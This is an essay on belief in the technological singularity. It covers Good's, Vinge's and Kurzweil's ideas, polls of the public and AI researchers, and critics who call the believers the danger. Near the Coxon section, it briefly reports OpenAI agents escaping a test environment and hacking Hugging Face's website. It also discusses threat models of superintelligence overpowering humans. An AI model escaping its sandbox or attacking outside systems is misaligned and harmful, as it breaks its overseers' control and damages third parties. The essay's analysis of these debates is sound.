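# Belief in the Technological Singularity, and Why Critics Called the Believers the Real Danger

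## What do people mean by the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast and too great for humans to predict or control. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because it grows towards infinity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the function here is the rate of progress.

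Most versions of the idea start with an AI system that is good enough at AI research to design and build a more capable successor, which would then do the same. This process is called recursive self-improvement. If it happened quickly, it would produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence. The expected result is superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

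For decades the people who took the singularity seriously were mostly science-fiction writers, a few mathematicians and members of small mailing lists. Now the heads of AI companies talk about it in interviews. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as saying on a podcast in December 2026 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". In July he had said that we were already in it. Either statement is hard to call wrong because, as Sanders notes, nobody has agreed on a measurable threshold.

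Since about 2000, a series of critics have argued that people who believe in the singularity are a greater worry than the machines. To judge that claim, one has to know what these people believe, and "the singularity" can refer to at least three ideas.

### An explosion, a horizon and a curve

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design an even better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, but his argument is about cause and effect and doesn't depend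 on a date or a steady trend. It also leaves some room for prediction. Good guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's AI systems. He didn't think he was in a position to guess what later machines, designed by other machines, would be like.

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, made that last remark his main point. He first wrote about the singularity in a 1983 magazine column, but the version that spread was a talk he gave ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that once something smarter than humans drives progress, we are in the position of animals trying to foresee what humans will do. Science-fiction writers had noticed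 this first, he said, because those who tried to extrapolate carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future" that was getting closer.

Vinge saw AI as only one way to reach the singularity. He listed computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that without some greater-than-human mind, we would get a glut of technical riches but no singularity. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

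Vinge credited an earlier use of the word to the mathematician John von Neumann. The evidence is one sentence in an obituary by a fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958), titled *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. He does not say which speaker supplied the phrase, and Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress rather than superhuman minds. In complex analysis, a function still comes near every value however close you get to an essential singularity, so, unlike with a function that runs to infinity, no trend shows where it is heading. This technical meaning suits Vinge's idea very well, though the speakers may only have been talking loosely.

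Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who now works at Google, has the opposite attitude to prediction. He argues that technological change feeds on itself and therefore accelerates, and that people underestimate this because they intuitively expect change to be linear. He thinks one can predict dates by extending the curves of past progress, and he expects AI to match humans by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045.

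AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045, the later date in his 2005 book of that name. He estimated that by the early 2030s, a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world was already spending more than 10¹¹ dollars a year on computation, so even if spending never grew, one year's worth would buy about 10²⁵ computations per second. To get a date for the singularity from this projection, he also had to estimate how much machine computation it would take to cause a large disruption to human society. AI Impacts describes that estimate as a guess, and the 2045 date depends on it.

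Kurzweil has kept his date for the singularity but lowered his prediction of what it will bring. He used to say that by 2045 people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The publisher's description of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, puts the increase by that year at a millionfold, which is a thousand times smaller.

None of these three men kept strictly to his own idea. Vinge quoted Good at length and relied on hardware trends for his dates. Kurzweil, in a question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near*, describes machines gaining access to their own design and improving it in ever faster cycles, which is the same idea as Good's explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, tried to separate the three ideas in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argued that they support one another in their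 modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, some people extend Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to make predictions about 2099, well after they expect smarter-than-human AI to arrive. They are assuming that the smarter minds won't speed the curve up, which contradicts Good, and that we can foresee what those minds will do, which contradicts Vinge.

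A person can accept one of these ideas and reject the other two. A programmer might believe only in the intelligence explosion, expecting AI systems to start designing their successors and to leave people far behind within a year or two. She expects long stalls and then a jump, not a smooth curve. She also doesn't think the outcome is unknowable, since you can predict that a chess program better than you will win even if you can't predict its next move.

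A geneticist might accept only the idea of a horizon. He thinks biology will produce a generation of people far cleverer than anyone alive, and that we can't picture the world they will live in. But he also thinks each gain in intelligence will be harder to achieve than the last, so he expects no runaway growth, and he thinks nobody can predict when breakthroughs will come.

An economist who plots the price of computing against time, and uses the trend to predict cheap energy and longer lives in the 2040s, accepts Kurzweil's curve. If she expects humans to keep running the research throughout, she doesn't accept Good's idea that machines will design ever better machines. Her confidence about the 2040s also contradicts Vinge's claim that we can't predict what follows the singularity.

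### Who counts as a singularitarian

Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Plus was an Extropian, one of a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome human limits, including death. Ten years later, the word was familiar enough that More (2001) mentioned it as one of the obvious entries he had not yet added in his update of the Extropians' lexicon.

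By then Yudkowsky had changed the meaning of "Singularitarian". He wanted to build a movement, so he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it, according to his later account, quoted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) cited an older definition about advocating an idea and replaced it with "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Thinking the event possible, or even probable, was no longer enough. He also graded how actively people helped, giving 25% for helping when an occasion arose, 50% for looking for occasions, and 80% for planning and creating them.

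He added conditions, partly to keep out people he expected would embarrass him. The singularity had to be a natural, non-mystical event that people bring about with technology. A singularitarian also had to be willing to share whatever fate it brought to everyone else. This excluded anyone working towards a singularity in the hope of uploading their own mind first and leaving the rest of humanity behind.

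Kurzweil broadened the term "singularitarian" again. His 2005 book, which has a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", applies it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, a wiki page on a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, lists even broader uses, the broadest of which covers anyone who predicts a singularity. It also records Yudkowsky's suggestion, perhaps a joke, that the original activists call themselves the "Elder Singularitarians". The most useful definition for judging the critics' charge is someone who expects a singularity and thinks people should act now to bring it about safely.

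Yudkowsky became cautious only after co-founding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At first he wanted to build a very intelligent machine as soon as possible, because he expected it to be benevolent. Within eight months he had begun to doubt this, and he turned from building powerful AI to building AI that would be friendly to people. The April 2001 revision of the *Principles* shows the change under way. In it, Yudkowsky recalls having been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical" and says this is probably still true, but admits that things have become more complicated.

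The Singularity Institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. It then dropped "Singularity" from its name, and by the end of January 2013 it was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Editors also put the new name into old pages, including Yudkowsky's 2007 post. Kurzweil's side kept the word. In 2009 he and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X-Prize, had announced a Singularity University, which offered courses on fast-moving technologies to students and executives.

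### Hope, fear and hurry

For the purposes of the critics' charge, a believer is anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely enough, and soon enough, to act on. A sceptic thinks it is too unlikely or too distant for that. Believers agree that the stakes are enormous, but they disagree about most other questions, including whether to build AI that could cause such an explosion.

Kurzweil is the leading hopeful one. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, reports his latest forecast, which is that within six years science will add at least a year of healthy life for every year a person lives. (Scientists, Gefen writes, are intrigued but far from convinced.)

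The best-known believers who fear the singularity are Yudkowsky, since he changed his mind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a machine much smarter than us might pursue goals that leave no room for us, and that we might get no second chance to correct it. In a review, Brundage (2015) judged the book much clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature, which included a good deal of journalism.

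Other people want AI to come faster. Altman described himself on the December podcast as a "natural-born tech accelerationist", but in the same conversation he said that governments would have to limit how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, and that his confidence in nothing going wrong under full recursive self-improvement was "not super-high". A clearer and much older example is Good's 1965 paper, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

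People move between these positions or hold two at once. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, written by a self-described singularitarian, says that AI with human-level general ability could arrive within a few decades, that it would be very hard to control, and that the outcome could be catastrophic or wonderful. Vinge also listed both human extinction and a universe of benevolent gods among the possibilities, and he did not think anyone could stop the process. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures someone else gets there first.

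Some critics compare belief in the singularity to religious faith. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls the singularity "the rapture for nerds", names its "near-term certainty" as its most urgent feature, and presents Vinge and Kurzweil as two prophets with different deadlines. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* begins by comparing Yudkowsky's belief to a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. Grouping Vinge with Kurzweil is partly fair, since both relied on hardware trends, but Vinge was not certain that the singularity would happen. In his essay, he explains how it might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1993 could have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain, and hardware might stop improving before it closed the gap. His list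 of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

### The charge against the believers

Critics argue that belief in the singularity distorts how people judge and handle the AI that already exists. Whether that makes believers a greater worry than the machines depends on four separate claims the critics make. The first is that the belief is unfounded. The second is that it distracts from the present harms of AI, such as fraud, surveillance, discrimination, job loss and cyberattacks. The third is that it makes people reckless, because anyone who expects such a large prize will race for it. The fourth is that believers are worse than sceptics at predicting what AI will do next.

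Any of these criticisms could be true without the others. Belief in the singularity could be well founded and still crowd out other concerns, or mistaken and still make its holders careful. The criticisms also apply to different people. If talk of the singularity is a distraction, warnings about it probably distract people more than Kurzweil's promises about ageing do. The charge of recklessness fits a company that is trying to build superintelligence first, but it fits someone campaigning to stop that company only if the warnings themselves drew people into the race. Kurzweil's forecasts are the easiest to check because he published dates. Whether the belief is unfounded depends on which belief a critic means. A slowdown in the growth of computing power would count heavily against Kurzweil's date of 2045, but much less against Good's argument, which depends on whether machines can do the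 research.

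## How widespread is the belief, among the public and among AI researchers?

Most Americans are worried about AI, and in some polls a majority says it could end humanity. But few seem to expect an intelligence explosion. AI researchers are divided about it, and the belief is most common inside the companies that build the most advanced systems.

Polls on this subject are easy to misread. Someone can fear AI without believing it will ever improve itself, and small changes in wording can shift answers by tens of percentage points, or by decades when the question is about dates.

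### What the public fears

In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control. These fears do not necessarily imply belief in the singularity, since 61% of respondents to the same survey said AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. If everyone answered the questions about extinction and intelligence, at least 14% thought both that AI would probably destroy humanity and that it would never surpass human intelligence.

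This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a fairly stupid machine could do enormous damage if it controlled weapons or if someone used it to design a virus. Many people seem to have that kind of danger in mind. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

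The same poll found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 43% were concerned. Opinion probably did change somewhat, but it is also much easier to agree that something could potentially threaten humanity than that it will end it. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, another 2026 survey, found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Because that category includes AI, the share should have been at least as high as for AI alone. The gap between 41% and 73% is therefore mostly due to wording, unless the warnings of September 2026 changed many minds.

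It is also unclear what a "concerned" person believes. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that YouGov's 2023 question is ambiguous. One respondent might factor in how unlikely they think extinction is when reporting their worry, while another might only mean that extinction would be very bad.

Even when pollsters ask about the size of the risk, the headline figure depends on which answers are counted. The polling firm Public First surveyed Americans online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted everyone who thought the risk at least moderate. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, gives the breakdown: 17% thought the end of humanity almost certain,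 46% called the risk large or moderate, 15% called it small and 7% saw none. A headline could just as accurately have reported the 78% who saw any risk or the 17% who thought the outcome almost certain.

Few voters behave as if they expect human extinction from AI soon, let alone an intelligence explosion. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, so most of those who expected extinction must have ranked at least two other issues above AI.

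The poll that comes closest to measuring belief in an intelligence explosion is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The pollsters described "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of work, and "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at almost everything and can design better AI systems. Three-quarters of respondents thought that someone would develop expert-level AI, and 67% thought the same of superhuman AI. But few thought that the first would quickly lead to the second, even though the pollsters had told them that many AI researchers think the step could take months or even weeks. That description should, if anything, have pushed respondents towards expecting a fast jump. The poll's sponsor was the Future of Life Institute, a charity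 that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), concentrates on the support for regulation.

A 2023 survey seems to give the opposite result. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the median American expected artificial general intelligence in two years, human-level AI in five years, and superintelligence also in five. Taken literally, this means no delay at all between matching humans and far exceeding them. However, the institute gave respondents no definitions, and I suspect

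 that many of them treated the three terms as near-synonyms.

Americans disagree about whether AI has caught up with people at thinking. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), a July 2026 survey of 1,110 adult citizens, 33% said AI was better than people at questions that need complex reasoning, and 28% said it was worse. On questions that need creativity, 37% said people were better and 25% said AI was. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled towards AI after two years of warming to it, and that young adults had become more sceptical about its effect on jobs, among other things, but people can hold these views without having any opinion on superintelligence.

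### What AI researchers expect

Researchers have answered more precise questions. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of experts, including the hundred most cited people in AI. Their *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025) reports that the experts expected superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, though thirty years would be slow for an intelligence explosion.

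*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in autumn 2023 among 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. A subset of 299 judged an argument for an intelligence explosion. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, the argument goes, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". The median researcher gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

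That median conceals a wide spread. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 survey, has the full set of answers:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers, 2016 |
| --- | --- |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found that half of researchers thought the argument unlikely to be right, 29% thought it more likely right than wrong, and the rest gave it about even odds. The same result could be reported as half of researchers giving the argument at least about even odds.

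When Grace and colleagues asked about speed directly, the answers were more cautious. In 2023, the median researcher put the chance of explosive technological progress at 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans, the figures were 10% and 60%. The typical researcher therefore thought superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI, but over decades.

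All these questions also presupposed human-level AI. A researcher could accept the whole argument but think it irrelevant for a century, which would make her a sceptic here. The predicted dates therefore matter, and wording affects them more than any other answers. Asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers gave even odds by 2047. Asked the same about every *occupation*, they gave even odds by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The question's format also changed the answers. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the even-odds date for tasks 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

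The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. A different group, asked about the same outcome *resulting from human inability to control AI*, gave 10%. The second event is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Presumably the mention of losing control made the danger easier to imagine. The public's estimates can vary much more with how the question is presented. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen examples of the odds of rare events.

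Survey results also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such surveys, warns that they may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Before an event on the subject at Harvard, the audience gave a median answer of about 50% to a question adapted from the one on which researchers had given a median of 5%.

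The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, alongside "superforecasters", who have strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so "experts expect it by 2050" would misreport the result.

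Other groups expect it much sooner. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI system moved 22 years closer between January 2022 and June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The volunteers in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, who presumably follow the subject closely, expected it even sooner.

| Who answered | When | What they were dating | Central forecast |
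| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Metaculus users, *Futures with Digital Minds* | June 2025 | First general AI system | 2033 |
| Volunteers, AI Futures Project | 2025 forecasting exercise | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at most non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
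| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

These dates don't measure belief in an intelligence explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer by asking how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave an average 11% chance to the top level, which Silver reserves for changes as large as the rise of humans. They thought AI would most likely rank with electricity, and gave that a 35% chance. In late 2025 the institute built a round of questions around the idea of AI improving AI, but *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* deals with indicators such as coding scores, junior hiring and data-centre capacity, which people can forecast without taking a view on whether an explosion will happen.

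*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But 16 of the 25 interviews included some scepticism about explosive growth, usually for technical reasons such as limited computing power. The sample was not random, because the interviewers found some participants by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk.

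The clearest division was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and that their managers encouraged it. One academic said that anyone who raised it in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers attributed the difference to having seen first-hand how earlier objections failed. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. Some company researchers admitted that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so agreement inside a company is partly a result of who works there.

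### How the belief reached the heads of companies

In June 2025, Sam Altman published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that the takeoff had already started, but expected people to experience it as a series of manageable changes. This is closer to Kurzweil's view that change accelerates smoothly than to Vinge's view that we can't predict what comes after the singularity.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more specific. In May 2026 he told the news site Axios that an AI model had a better than 60% chance of fully training its own successor by the end of 2028. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he imagined telling a system to "make a better version of yourself" and leaving it to do so without help. That would be recursive self-improvement, but not necessarily an explosion, since each successor might be only slightly better or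 take longer to build. A research agenda from the institute that Clark heads at Anthropic used the words "intelligence explosion" and included the question of how company leaders, boards and governments could hold a fire drill for one. Axios described the agenda as partly a way for Anthropic to position itself as the responsible company, but took the admission seriously.

By September, several prominent figures in AI had written about a possible intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has among its co-authors Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Co-writing a paper about what would happen in an explosion doesn't necessarily mean they expect one.

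Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his post on X, which said that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives softened their language for the press but admitted their fear in private. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) also quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

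Two people still at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He also said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

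These posts are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe. Critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations or attract favourable regulation, but *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. Hubinger's figure is less unusual than the reaction to it suggests. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, though without Hubinger's deadline of a decade.

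The posts are much weaker evidence that the belief is true. Coxon did not describe an experiment, a model or an internal document that an outsider could check. Forlini and the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz complained about this, and the computer scientist Cal Newport also criticized the warnings. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models, but conceded that the warnings were impossible to validate. Insiders' access to those models is a reason to listen to them, but it would be a stronger reason if the companies didn't also attract people who already believed.

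Within two days Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. Forlini thought it might be the first AI warning to reach the mainstream, and noted that the singer Sheryl Crow had urged her followers to take it seriously. Forlini attributed part of the post's success to timing, because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Politico poll a week later, 48% wanted to pause development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue. But at the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, a share that had barely changed since March.

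## Who said the believers are the danger, and what was their argument?

Jaron Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, made the earliest well-known version of the charge. Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, thought that many of his friends and colleagues shared six beliefs, which he called "cybernetic totalism". Five are about what the world is like, for example that people are nothing more than patterns of information, or that faster hardware will bring better software. The sixth is the singularity, the belief that computers will soon overwhelm people and transform life on Earth, perhaps around 2020.

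Lanier doubted that this would happen, mainly because software was improving much more slowly than hardware. But he complained more about what the belief did to people in the meantime. In Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't, people usually conclude that the computer has become as clever as a person. Lanier pointed out that the person might instead have become as stupid as a computer, and he thought this happened every day. Americans took out loans they didn't need because credit-rating programs rewarded borrowing, and they kept trusting the ratings during a wave of bankruptcies.

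Lanier argued that a program has only the authority people give it. In his view, people who expect machines to become persons give programs more authority than they deserve and put up with their faults. He thought this belief makes machines look as if they act on their own and lets the people who design and own them escape responsibility. He saw "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility".

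He had little evidence that believers put up with bad software more than other people do. One of his examples was the features in Microsoft Word that guess what you are trying to type, but a company can ship an irritating feature without having any view about the singularity. His point about responsibility is much stronger, because even if an intelligence explosion were possible, somebody would still have chosen to build the machine that started it.

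Lanier himself made the frightening prediction that the gap between the very rich and everyone else might grow until the rich were nearly immortal and hardly the same species. He objected to bold speculation about technology only when it left out people's choices.

Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that he agreed with at least one of Lanier's six objections. Like Lanier, he rejected the view that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. So the most famous believer in the singularity did not hold all the beliefs that were supposed to lead people to believe in it. Lanier had admitted that his opponents didn't all think alike but gave them a single name anyway, and later critics had the same problem of grouping together people whose views differed.

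### Who the myth benefits

Fourteen years later, after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence, Lanier (2014) added an economic point to the argument in *The Myth Of AI*. Translation programs worked by matching new text against a huge number of human translations. Because slang and news keep changing, companies needed new examples every day, and they took them from millions of translators without paying or telling them. If a company presents the result as an artificial mind, people forget the translators, whose pay was falling. Lanier compared this to telling labourers that they are building pyramids for a god, when it is the priests who benefit.

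He concluded that "the mythology is the problem, not the algorithms". He liked the algorithms, and had been chief scientist of a face-recognition company that Google bought. He also liked many of the people who believed the myth.

The translators' story shows that a myth can be useful to a company, but not that the myth caused the harm. A company that can take data for free has a good reason to do so, whatever anyone believes about artificial minds. The myth may still weaken resistance. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a later version of this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can. It argues that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable, which gives governments an excuse for doing nothing about the AI that already affects their citizens.

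Lanier also argued that worrying about superintelligence is a mistake even if all you care about is safety. If anyone could print a small drone that kills people, it would make little difference whether teenagers or an AI system sent the drones out, because either way society would have to find a way to control them. This argument is convincing for drones but less so for a system that acts by persuading people or breaking into computers, since there is then no single device to control.

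In his first essay, Lanier wondered what the philosopher Daniel Dennett, his old opponent in arguments about consciousness, thought of the singularity. In 2015, in Edge's *The Singularity*, Dennett compared the singularity to an urban legend, a barely possible story that ends with an enjoyable fright. He thought the fright distracted people from a more immediate danger, that they would hand over control to machines that can't think.

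Nobody has to decide to do this, because each step makes sense on its own. It would be silly to do long calculations by hand when you have a calculator, or to refuse satellite navigation. If a diagnostic system is more reliable than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as people didn't overestimate what the machines understood and didn't lose their own skills, but he thought both conditions would be hard to meet.

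Dennett's argument barely depends on the believers. People stop reading maps because satellite navigation works, not because they expect superintelligence, so he can blame believers only for taking up attention. The danger he described also exists only while machines are less competent than people think. It would shrink if machines became better than people at running things, but the danger he dismissed would then grow.

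### Two churches

In spring 2015, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, criticized the deniers as well as the believers in his essay *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L*. He described them as two churches. The believers, or Singularitarians, have what he called three dogmas: superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, it might well dominate humanity, and people alive today have a duty to prevent it or make it benign. The deniers, or "AItheists", say that computers only shuffle symbols and can therefore never think, and conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

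Floridi thought the Singularitarians relied on three bad arguments. The first is that we would be in deep trouble if superintelligence appeared. Floridi agreed, but replied that the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. The second is that superintelligence *could* appear. Floridi accepted this only in the sense that a relative you have never heard of could have just left you ten million dollars. The third is that computing power is growing exponentially, but growth of this kind often levels off. Floridi illustrated this with a joke from *The Economist*, which noted that the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to more than 30, and calculated that at that rate turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years.

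He had once found all this funny. He changed his mind because intelligent people such as Bill Gates had joined in, and because he had come to find the worry "irresponsibly distracting". He called it a preoccupation of rich countries and said it made people forget famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disasters.

Floridi objected that the AItheists missed what had really changed. Machines that understand nothing were beating people at more and more tasks, transforming work, friendship, war and politics. A phone can beat a chess master without thinking. *Should we be afraid of AI?*, which he published in 2016, makes the same division into churches. It uses the chatbot Tay as its example of real AI. Microsoft had to remove Tay from Twitter after 16 hours because users had taught it to admire Hitler.

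Floridi argued against the AItheists that machines can outperform people at tasks without understanding anything, which is a problem for his own dismissal of the Singularitarians. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and designing machines is a task. If software can land an aircraft and win at chess without understanding either, we need some special reason to think it couldn't do AI research the same way. Floridi's reason was that nobody had any idea how to begin building "true AI", but by his own account a machine doesn't have to be true AI to outperform us.

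Unlike most people in this debate, he offered a bet. He promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal at the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition, before 16 July 2018. No program did, but the bet ran for only about three years, and Kurzweil, for one, had not expected AI to match humans until 2029.

### The view from outside

*Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) is the text of a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave at a web conference in Zagreb. He raised technical objections, such as that nobody can operate on their own brain to become a better brain surgeon, but the more original part of the talk was about whether it is wise to listen to the believers' arguments at all.

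Cegłowski imagined people in robes coming to your door to say that a UFO will arrive in two years. You could take what he called the inside view and judge their arguments on their merits. They have spent years on the subject and you have spent an hour, so they may well convince you. Or you could take the outside view and notice that they live in a remote compound, wear beads and speak in unison. Cegłowski thought the outside view was the better guide here. He knew he was easy to persuade, because late-night radio shows about UFOs used to frighten him on the drive home.

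His argument depends on the claim that very clever people can defend strange conclusions so well that a listener can't find a mistake, whether or not there is one. Failing to refute them is therefore weak evidence that they are right. If their movement also looks like the kind that is usually wrong, he argues, a listener should decline to act on their conclusion, even without being able to say what is wrong with the reasoning.

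Cegłowski thought that the movement's members multiply enormous stakes by tiny probabilities, so that nothing else seems worth working on. He also thought that they gain credibility with one another by holding outlandish ideas, that they consider the matter urgent, and that they need money.

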